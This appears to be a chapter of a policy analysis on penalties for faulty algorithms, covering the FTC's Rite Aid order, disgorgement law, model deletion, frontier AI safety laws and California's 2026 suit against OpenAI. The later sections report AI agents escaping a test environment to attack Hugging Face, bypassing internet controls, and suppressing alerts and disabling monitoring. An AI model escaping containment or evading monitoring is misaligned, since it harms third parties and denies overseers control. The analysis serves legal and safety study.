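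The order did more about accuracy than most of the penalties in the earlier cases. According to the FTC, after the ban Rite Aid would need solid proof that any automated biometric security system was accurate before using it. It would also have to shut the system down if it had reason to believe inaccuracies were contributing to a risk of harm. The company would have to notify shoppers in writing when it added them to such a system or acted against them because of it, so they could complain about mistakes.

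But the order was a small burden for Rite Aid, because the company had stopped using face recognition three years earlier. It was also in bankruptcy. After filing a second time, it closed its last 89 stores in October 2025 (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*), with more than three years left on the ban.

*FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, published by the privacy campaign group EPIC, quotes a lawyer who said that the deletion of the algorithms should be a warning to other companies. It may be a warning to a company whose business depends on its algorithm, but a shop that wants to reduce theft could draw a different lesson, since Rite Aid used an untested system for eight years and then paid no penalty.

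### Why there was no penalty

An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had "eliminated one of the commission's best tools for obtaining monetary relief". In that case, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a lower court had ordered a payday lending business to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC had relied for decades on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to recover money for consumers, but the Court held unanimously that the section, which mentions only injunctions, does not allow this.

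The agency's remaining powers depend on what the firm did and what it knew. *The Case for Resurrecting the FTC Act's Penalty Offense Authority*, which Chopra and Levine published after the ruling, sets out these powers. Chopra dissented from the Facebook settlement as a commissioner, and Levine ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when it settled with Rite Aid.

| What the firm did | What the FTC can obtain |
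|---|---|
| An unfair or deceptive act, for the first time | An order to stop, but no money except in a settlement |
| An act that a reasonable person would know was dishonest or fraudulent | Compensation for consumers, after the FTC has first won a final order in its own proceedings |
| A breach of an FTC rule | Compensation, and civil penalties if the breach was knowing |
| A breach of an earlier FTC order against the same firm | Civil penalties, compensation and disgorgement |
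| A practice that the FTC condemned in a contested case against another firm | Civil penalties, if the firm knew of the decision |

The *AMG* ruling does not fully explain the outcome for Rite Aid, because the company was already under an FTC order whose violation could lead to civil penalties. The order came from a 2010 data-security settlement, in which Rite Aid promised, among other things, to check that its vendors could protect personal information. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had been violating the order since at least 2017. Yet the complaint described the violation as another unfair practice and specifically requested only an injunction.

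The FTC gave no reason for this choice. Rite Aid's bankruptcy is one plausible explanation, since courts must consider a firm's ability to pay, and creditors might have borne much of a penalty. The 2010 order concerned the security of personal data. A penalty for breaking it would have punished poor checks on vendors, so Rite Aid would still have paid nothing for the false matches.

### Paying only for the second offence

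The first row of the table covers many cases of companies misleading people about an algorithm or using one carelessly. If the penalty for a first offence is zero, the expected penalty is zero however likely the FTC is to detect the offence. Facebook paid nothing when it settled its first privacy case with the FTC in 2012. It paid the $5 billion penalty seven years later, for breaking that settlement. Google also paid nothing in 2011. When the FTC accused it of breaking the resulting order a year later, Google paid a penalty that the FTC estimated was more than five times the company's gain. That would have been enough to deter Google if it had expected at least a one-in-five chance of paying.

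Chopra and Levine propose to close this gap with a power Congress created in 1975, shown in the last row of the table. The FTC must first rule, in a contested case in its own proceedings, that a practice is unfair or deceptive. It can then send that ruling to other companies in the industry. Any company that receives the ruling and continues the practice can owe a civil penalty for its first offence, up to $43,280 per violation in 2020.

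The agency used this power widely at first, notifying more than 2,000 firms within about five years, and then almost abandoned it in the 1980s. In the decade before the article, it used the power once, to warn 78 retailers about selling rayon as bamboo. Four of them later paid a total of $1.26 million. In October 2021 the FTC took up the proposal and sent notices to 70 for-profit colleges, then to more than 700 companies that might use fake reviews or endorsements.

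There is little evidence that the notices deter firms. A commissioner testified in 1982 that they had quickly brought a high level of voluntary compliance, but nobody compared the firms that received them with similar firms that did not. The argument for them is still strong, because a notice raises both the penalty and the firm's estimate of its chance of being caught. Shimshack and Ward found that paper mills responded to a fine on a neighbour mainly because it changed their estimate of their own chance of being caught.

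The FTC would have difficulty finding an earlier ruling on inaccurate algorithms to send to companies. A settlement does not count, so the agency cannot use the Rite Aid order to threaten the next retailer that installs untested face recognition. It would have to litigate a similar case to a final decision in its own proceedings. A company that receives a notice can also argue in court that its conduct is different or that the original ruling was wrong. These protections are reasonable, but they make the power slow to apply to a new technology.

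### Net profits, returned to victims

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) still has the kind of power that the FTC lost. Judges began ordering disgorgement in SEC cases in the 1970s, although no statute mentioned it. Over time, the orders often exceeded the defendant's profit and the money went to the US Treasury, which made disgorgement hard to distinguish from a penalty.

The Supreme Court limited the SEC's use of disgorgement in *Liu v. SEC* (2020). Charles Liu and his wife had raised nearly $27 million from foreign investors for a cancer treatment centre and spent most of it on marketing and salaries. The Court held that the SEC could recover only net profits, so judges must deduct legitimate expenses. Costs that only furthered the fraud need not be deducted, but payments for things such as a lease or medical equipment might be. The SEC also had to return the money to the wronged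 investors and could not routinely send it to the Treasury.

Deducting expenses can matter more than any other step in calculating disgorgement. Under *Liu*, the amount Trivago had to give up would have depended mainly on whether a judge accepted its spending on misleading advertising as a legitimate expense.

In *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the SEC can obtain disgorgement without showing that investors lost money. Ongkaruck Sripetch had run frauds involving at least 20 companies with very cheap shares. In some of these frauds, he and his partners bought shares, promoted them to others and sold when the price rose. The SEC asked for more than $4.1 million, and Sripetch objected that it had not shown any investor losses. He has to repay over $3 million, according to The Daily Record's *Supreme Court backs SEC in fight over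 'disgorgement' power* (2026).

Justice Gorsuch explained that disgorgement is based on the wrongdoer's gain rather than the victim's loss, which is the basis for damages. One of his examples was a Kentucky man who opened a cave to tourists when about a third of it lay under a neighbour's land. The neighbour could not reach the cave from his own property and had lost nothing, but a court still awarded him a third of the profits.

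The same reasoning would help against algorithms whose errors earn the firm money without measurably hurting anyone. Uber's riders, for example, paid the correct taxi fare despite the inflated estimates. A regulator with the SEC's powers could still seek Uber's gains if it showed that the estimates had violated the riders' legal rights. But the ruling concerns securities law and does not restore what the FTC lost in *AMG*.

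The justices left open whether the SEC may keep disgorged money when it cannot feasibly return it to victims. Campbell, Nowak and colleagues note in *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement* that the constitutional status of disgorgement is also unsettled. Justice Thomas would require a jury trial, as the Court already does when the SEC seeks penalties for fraud. For algorithms, the first question may matter more, because many people never learn that software misjudged them. If disgorged money must always go to victims, a firm has a reason not to keep records that identify them.

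### Which profits came from the error?

The SEC conceded in the Sripetch case that it can take only profits that the violation caused. Bloomberg Tax's *What the SEC Gave Up to Win Its Supreme Court Disgorgement Case* therefore advises defence lawyers to contest whether the violation caused the profit and how the profit was calculated. There will be much to contest on both points when the violation is a faulty algorithm.

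Suppose a lender's scoring model wrongly rates some reliable borrowers as risky, and the lender charges them more interest. The model makes mistakes in 5% of its decisions. The lender earns $50 million from the loans and would have earned $40 million with an accurate model. A court could calculate the profit from the error in at least three ways:

- It could divide the profit as the Kentucky court did. The mistakes are 5% of the decisions, so the lender gives up $2.5 million.
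- It could compare the faulty model with an accurate one, which gives $10 million.
- It could decide that the lender should not have used the model at all until it had tested it. The lender then gives up most or all of the $50 million, depending on what it would have earned without a model.

The second method is usually right because it measures what the firm gained by not complying. Dividing the profit in proportion works for a cave, where tourists pay to see the whole cave, but an overcharged borrower may be far more profitable than an average one. The third method fits a law that makes testing a condition of using the system. Even then, the lender could argue that it would have passed the test within a month and should give up only one month's profit.

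The second method also needs an accurate model to compare with, and the lender may never have built one. If it had, borrowers offered lower rates might have taken larger loans, and competitors might have changed their own prices. Economists hired by each side can make different assumptions about these responses.

Before *AMG*, courts let the FTC start with the firm's total revenue from the unlawful practice, and the firm then had to prove that the true figure was lower. This worked well against outright frauds, but Chopra and Levine report that large companies hired experts whose surveys found little harm to consumers. The FTC often settled for no money rather than pay for its own experts and risk losing. Putting the burden of proof on the company therefore helps only if the regulator can afford to test the company's evidence.

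Disgorgement can also leave a firm with part of its gain even when everyone agrees on the figures. Chopra and Levine give the example of a company that saves $10 million by cutting corners and, as a result, charges customers $90 million in inaccurate late fees. If it invests this direct gain of $100 million in a successful marketing campaign, courts generally cannot recover the further profits.

### Deleting the model

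A court or agency can order a company to delete a model without estimating what the model earned. The FTC first required this of Cambridge Analytica in 2019, when the company was already bankrupt. Two later cases involved companies still in business.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC accused it of switching on face recognition for most users without asking them, using some of their photos to develop face recognition software that it sold to businesses, and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum paid no penalty but agreed to delete the photos from closed accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' consent, and every face recognition model it had developed with users' photos.

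Kurbo was a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC alleged that it had collected children's data without properly informing parents or getting their consent. The children's privacy rule it allegedly broke let the government seek a civil penalty for a first offence. In 2022 the companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

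The FTC did not publish an estimate of what deletion cost either company. Deletion generally costs a firm the price of rebuilding the model plus the profit lost in the meantime. If a model earns $1 million a month, and replacing it takes six months and $4 million, deletion costs the firm $10 million. If a replacement is ready, deletion costs almost nothing. Everalbum was probably closer to the second case, because it had closed the Ever app in August 2020 and said that its newest model did not use the app's photos.

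Deletion also lets the firm keep the profit it has already made from the model. It is therefore the strongest deterrent when most of the profit is still to come, as with a newly launched product, and the weakest when the model is nearly obsolete. A firm that expects to replace its models every year risks losing only a few months' use of one.

Deletion by itself also does not make the next model more accurate. Everalbum and Kurbo had to destroy algorithms because of how they had obtained the data, and those algorithms may have worked well. The Rite Aid order is more relevant to accuracy because it combined deletion with a duty to test any future system.

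It is difficult to verify that a firm has deleted a model. Everalbum had to swear to the deletion under penalty of perjury, and Rite Aid's chief executive had to certify each year that the company was following its order. But engineers can copy a model file in minutes, so an inspector who finds no copy on the company's servers cannot rule out one elsewhere. A firm can also use an old model's outputs to train a new one.

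A firm that lies about deletion breaks an FTC order and can owe civil penalties, so compliance again depends on the chance of being caught. Rite Aid's record under an earlier order is not encouraging. That order, from 2010, required outside experts to assess the company's data security every two years. According to the FTC, the experts warned Rite Aid in 2020 and 2022 that it was not checking its vendors properly, and it had still not corrected all the problems by December 2023.

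In January 2025 the FTC finalised another deletion order, which required Gravy Analytics, a company that sold data on people's movements, to delete its historical location data and any products developed from it.

### Disgorgement, a fixed cap or both

Disgorgement grows with a firm's gain, but it leaves a firm that is caught no worse off than if it had obeyed the law. A penalty with a fixed cap can far exceed a small gain but hardly reduces a large one. With a cap of $1 million, a firm that gained $100,000 can be fined ten times that sum, while a firm that gained $100 million keeps 99% of it even after paying the maximum.

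If a court can impose either the maximum penalty or disgorgement but not both, disgorgement takes more from the firm when its gain is above $1 million, and the penalty takes more when the gain is below that. The chance of being caught does not affect this comparison, because it reduces both expected costs in the same proportion.

Using both is more effective than either alone. If G is the gain, P the penalty and p the chance of having to pay, the firm expects to keep:

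G − p(G + P) = (1 − p)G − pP

The violation loses money when P is greater than G(1 − p)/p. The table uses this formula to show the gain below which a violation loses money if the maximum penalty is $1 million.

| Chance of having to pay | Disgorgement alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | $250,000 | $333,000 |
| 50% | None | $500,000 | $1 million |
| 90% | None | $900,000 | $9 million |
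| 100% | The firm breaks even | $1 million | Any gain |

Adding disgorgement to a penalty with a low cap achieves very little when detection is unlikely. If detection is almost certain, disgorgement removes nearly all of the expected gain, and even a modest penalty then makes the violation unprofitable. Combining the two could therefore work well where a firm has to report its error rates or where everyone can see the violation. For hidden errors, the penalty itself has to grow with the gain. If a firm has a one-in-four chance of paying, the penalty must be more than three times the gain to make the violation unprofitable, even with disgorgement. A maximum of three times the benefit, as in Australia, would therefore at most bring the firm to break-even.

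A penalty on top of disgorgement also supplies the margin that Polinsky and Shavell recommended in case a court underestimates the gain.

Disgorgement and civil penalties don't have to apply to the same conduct. If a court measures the gain correctly, disgorgement cannot make a firm overspend on accuracy, because it never leaves the firm worse off than compliance would have. A court could therefore order disgorgement even when the error was an honest mistake. It could add a penalty when the firm knew of the error and kept it, or when the firm, like Rite Aid, never tested the system.

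## Frontier AI safety laws and California's suit against OpenAI

Rite Aid got into trouble for using software that nobody had tested. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their models at length, but the tests can do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are software systems that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

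California already had a law on frontier AI safety, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the state sued OpenAI in November under a general law against unfair business practices, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation.

The frontier AI laws penalise developers for failing to assess, disclose or control serious dangers, not for their models' wrong answers. Developers can still have the same incentive as the owner of an inaccurate algorithm, because safeguards cost money and slow research.

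### What each law can charge

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main concern is catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The penalty section, reprinted in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies to a large developer that does any of the following:

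- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own safety framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to follow its own safety framework

The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A developer is "large" if its revenue was more than $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers also have to report critical incidents, but this section sets no penalty for failing to do so.

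The bill was tougher until its last weeks. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. The tech industry had lobbied for a weaker law, Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The amendments reduced both the maximum penalty and the chance of incurring it, since the attorney general is less likely to learn of a violation without audits. If audits would have doubled the chance of detection, the maximum expected penalty fell to a twentieth of its earlier level.

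A year earlier, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would instead have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first offence, and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $500 million of computing power to train, the caps would have been $50 million and $150 million. The penalties would have applied only if the model caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

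New York's RAISE Act followed the same path as SB 53. The legislature first approved penalties of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, but the final law caps them at $1 million and $3 million. Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315. The California, New York and Illinois laws all center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

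| Law or bill | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% |
| California's SB 53, before the late amendments | $10 million |
| California's SB 53, as enacted | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, final version | $1 million, then $3 million |
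| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |

Of the caps now in force, only the European one rises with the developer's revenue. Its 3% of revenue exceeds its fixed €15 million once revenue passes €500 million, which is close to the revenue at which California's penalties begin to apply. California's maximum for one violation is always less than 0.2% of the violator's revenue in the previous year.

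The European Commission has had the power to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules for general-purpose models, gives the Commission misleading information, or refuses it access to a model for evaluation. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let the company reply, so a fine was unlikely within the first few months. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Given how companies responded to Europe's privacy regulators, developers may worry more about that power than about the fine.

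Congress has not passed a comparable law. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic is before Congress. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an earlier proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in 2025. It would set a minimum penalty instead of a cap. Developers would pay at least $1 million for each day they deploy an advanced system without taking part in a federal evaluation programme.

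### What counts as one violation

SB 53's penalty section does not define a violation. A developer that fails to report one incident has probably committed one violation, but the number is much less clear when a developer breaks its own safety framework. If a framework promises that staff will review the records of every test each week, and they skip the reviews for a year, a court could count one broken promise, for a maximum penalty of $1 million, or 52 missed reviews, for a maximum of $52 million.

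Unlike the Clean Air Act, the section also sets no daily penalty. If a court treats a lasting failure as a single violation, the developer would not face an added penalty for each day it continued. The court might consider a longer violation more severe, but the total penalty still could not exceed $1 million.

New York triples the penalty for repeat violations, but if the state discovers two lapses at the same time, the developer can argue that both were first violations. If that argument succeeds, the tripled penalty would apply only to a developer that breaks the law again after the state has caught it.

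A frontier developer releases a few models a year and publishes one framework, so most ways of counting violations under SB 53 produce small numbers. The totals are therefore unlikely to be as enormous as those Meta faced in New Mexico, which makes the cap more important than it was in that case.

### The case for low caps

Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, thought even $1 million was too much. They wrote to the committee that the bill imposed this fine for "a possible paperwork error" and risked punishing developers who had acted in good faith. They added that a developer may not know all the facts about an incident by the reporting deadline, 15 days after discovering it. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation without paying a fine.

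The objection about paperwork is weak, because $1 million is the maximum penalty and a court has to consider severity. The law also exempts misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and lets developers amend incident reports later. Under the 60-day period, anyone who stopped in time would have paid no penalty for a first offence. The FTC's limited powers have a similar effect for many companies that mislead people about their algorithms.

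A better argument for a low cap is that developers write their own frameworks. SB 53 lists the subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities and secures its models, but sets no standard for how well the developer must do these things. If breaking a promise cost $100 million, lawyers would advise developers to promise as little as possible. The public would then learn less, and the attorney general would have fewer promises to enforce. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by writing some minimum standards themselves.

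Low caps may also be enough for duties that cost little to meet. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told the committee that it and many other frontier developers already publish safety policies and reports on their models. Such a company saves very little by leaving out a document, so a $1 million penalty may well exceed the savings. The American paper mills were in a similar position, and modest fines kept them within their limits. But the same cap applies when a developer breaks a promise that is expensive to keep, such as holding back a model until its safeguards are ready, and $1 million may not outweigh the gain from an earlier release.

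When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". His reasons do not support the conclusion that no bill with large penalties could have become law in California.

### The risk tiers OpenAI did not publish

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first serious public accusation under SB 53. In February 2026, it claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it launched the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. In September, the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year.

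The September accusation concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May. As Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI said in the framework that it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would then assign the model a tier from one to three for each kind of risk, and each tier had its own safeguards. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no tiers for any of them.

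OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complies with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to serious risks. OpenAI says the newer document explains how the company's practices match particular legal requirements.

That answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, since OpenAI publicly gave Astra the older policy's highest rating, "critical", which clearly warned the public, though in a different format. The answer is less convincing for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. That risk had just materialised at Hugging Face.

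Only OpenAI knows whether it assigned the tiers. If it did not, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it did but kept them private, the dispute is about the reports that SB 53 requires with each new model, which must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. Either case could lead to a penalty.

The possible penalty is small. The maximum is $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each of the twelve missing tiers does. Reporting the tiers would have taken almost no work, so the omission may have been an oversight. But a high tier would have committed OpenAI to particular safeguards, which could have been expensive. No published evidence shows that OpenAI left the tiers out to avoid that expense.

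The Midas Project cannot take the matter to court. A watchdog can make a violation more likely to become known, but a developer pays a penalty only if the attorney general decides to spend time and money on a case worth a few million dollars.

### Why the July attack fell outside SB 53

At a hearing in August, an official from the governor's emergency office said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

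SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first three are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), if this leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and loss of control over a model, resulting in death or injury. LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that none of these three applied. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

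The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI thought the attack might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met them all.

The late amendments help explain the gap. Lawmakers narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so a developer that loses control of a dangerous system does not have to tell the state if nobody is hurt. The business groups' concern about excessive reporting was legitimate, but a regulator can learn much of what it would learn from an accident by studying a near miss, and reporting a near miss costs a developer very little compared with preventing one.

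The reporting rule also gives developers little incentive to monitor their own tests. The 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has none to report. LaRoche (2026) writes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer can therefore lower its chance of paying a penalty by keeping poor records.

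In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to close part of the gap. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

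With these changes, a developer could no longer avoid its duties by not looking for problems, but the $1 million cap would not rise. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) raises the possibility that the changes might also help OpenAI commercially, since smaller rivals would find the extra work harder to afford. A rule that benefits the company proposing it can still be good, and monitoring tests for attacks on other people's computers seems hard to object to.

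### What California alleges

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days.

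California alleges that OpenAI, which builds safeguards into the models it releases, deliberately left them out or removed them when it trained and experimented with new ones. The state says OpenAI ran these experiments in a test environment with exploitable flaws, although it knew that the models could be deceptive and destructive. It also says OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already got out and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

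Developers can have good reason to remove safeguards for a test. They need to know what a model can do without them, and testers may not see its abilities if it refuses every dangerous request. But removing safeguards makes it much more important to isolate the test environment and monitor the test, and the state says the isolation and monitoring were inadequate.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had disclosed only 27 such incidents publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. The total doesn't measure severity, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. But the difference between the two figures shows how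 little outsiders can learn about a developer's tests without the power to demand answers.

California's complaint describes a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and accuses OpenAI of continuing experiments despite evidence that its protections were inadequate. Bonta repeated the point in a 22 November newsletter, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

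OpenAI's own statements are the best evidence that it had something to gain. When it strengthened the security of its training and testing after the attack, it said that this had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The new safeguards also use computing power that could have gone into research. In the terms of the Clean Air Act, OpenAI had delayed some of these costs until after the attack and avoided others. This establishes that weaker safeguards were cheaper and faster, but the state will need internal documents like Meta's to show that managers chose them for that reason.

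The complaint also argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

### Why the state used general laws

California sued OpenAI under two laws that apply to almost any business. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state stop interference with rights that a community shares. Lawyers have traditionally used it against problems such as polluted water and blocked roads, and the state is applying it here to tests that could endanger any computer connected to the internet.

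SB 53 was poorly suited to the facts of the case. OpenAI had no clear duty to report the attack, so the state could hardly penalise it for failing to. The law punishes breaches of a company's published framework, not of every internal rule. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored its internal policies, so a claim that it broke its framework would have depended on how the framework was worded. A claim about misleading statements would have had to concern catastrophic risk or the framework, and to overcome the exemption for statements made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, by contrast, the state has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public.

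The general laws also allow remedies beyond penalties, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In the lawsuit, the state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return any money or property it obtained improperly, and surrender the profits. An order to remove a public danger can be very expensive, as it was for Meta in New Mexico's child safety case.

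A court order may matter most to a frontier developer. If the court requires OpenAI to prove that a test environment is secure before running dangerous experiments, every later experiment will take longer.

Making OpenAI surrender profits will be harder. The experimental models were not on sale, so the tests earned nothing directly. The state would have to show how much sooner OpenAI released a later product because it had tested with weak safeguards, and how much it earned from the earlier release.

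Relying on general law has a disadvantage for the state, because the judge must decide how much security a new kind of experiment needs, with few precedents. Under SB 53, a judge can compare what a developer did with what it promised. OpenAI could argue that lawmakers considered frontier AI carefully in 2025, chose a light transparency law, and did not intend courts to impose stricter duties through nuisance law. The state can reply that SB 53 was not meant to exempt AI companies from the rules that apply to everyone else. Bonta made roughly this point when he announced the suit, comparing AI models to cars and toys.

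The state could still use SB 53 in its suit, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices and so lets the state punish breaches of other laws. If documents in the case show that OpenAI broke its published framework, the state could add that breach to its claims.

### What $2,500 per violation could add up to

The state is seeking up to $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If both had to pay the full amount, the penalties for 200 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53.

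The total can't be predicted without knowing what the court will count. If it counts the 80 or so times that OpenAI lost control of its agents, the maximum is about $400,000. If it counts the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, the maximum is $3.5 million. Neither would be a significant cost to OpenAI. The claim that OpenAI misled the public could lead to a much larger penalty. If the court found that OpenAI had deceived ten million Californian users about its testing, and counted each user once, the maximum would be $50 billion.

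So the largest possible penalty, as in the New Mexico privacy case, would punish the company for what it said rather than for weak safeguards. But a frontier developer cannot avoid such a penalty by saying nothing about safety, because SB 53 requires it to publish a framework.

The judge will have a lot of discretion to set a penalty below the maximum. California law requires courts to consider how serious, persistent and wilful the conduct was, how long it lasted, and the defendant's assets, debts and net worth. A developer's wealth can therefore raise the penalty. The gain from the violation isn't on the list, but courts may consider other relevant circumstances, so the state can present evidence of that gain.

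### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a system for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

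Some of this is fair. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, and OpenAI admitted in an August report that its experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. It also paused some work on Astra until it had better security, which is the kind of delay the state accuses it of avoiding. The direct damage was also limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

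But other developers' breakouts don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. If the whole industry tests with weak safeguards, a developer that spends more on security falls behind its rivals, so each has a reason to wait for the others. A penalty against one could help the rest change if they believe they could be next. OpenAI's later improvements may persuade the judge that a strict order is unnecessary, though the complaint also cites more recent problems. In October the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That case seems closer to SB 53's fourth kind of incident than the attack on Hugging Face does.

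The case is at an early stage, and no court has tested the allegations.

Florida had already sued OpenAI under its own general laws on 1 June, before the attack. The suit concerns ChatGPT's safety and includes claims of deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. PPC Land (2026) reported that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, damages and disgorgement, and has also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Suing an executive could deter in a way that suing the company does not, because a penalty of a few million dollars is trivial for OpenAI but might not be for the person who decides when a model is ready.

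## What penalty would outweigh a frontier developer's gain

Whether a penalty is trivial to a company like OpenAI depends on how much the company gains from weak safeguards. No court has yet had to calculate that gain. But OpenAI's rival Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, before a planned share sale, and the figures are detailed enough for a rough estimate.

### What a developer can gain

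A developer that skips tests or security work saves wages, outside experts' fees and the price of equipment. A regulator could find these costs in the developer's accounts and calculate the gain much as the EPA does when a company fails to install a scrubber.

Tests also use computing power that could go to research or to paying customers. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). If safety tests and monitoring used 2% of that, a developer that skipped them would save about $112 million in three months. A regulator could measure this saving too, because developers keep records of how they use their computers. Computing power is scarce, so the amount saved may be worth more to the developer than it paid. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026)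 reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter, which turned an operating profit into a loss.

Weak checks on customers can also bring in money. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found breaking its usage policies, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). That share of first-half revenue is roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. Many of the breaches may have been minor, and Anthropic could make the estimate only because it looked for them.

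The gain from releasing a model early is harder to measure. Sales before and after earlier launches can provide a rough estimate, and the developer's own forecasts may provide a better one.

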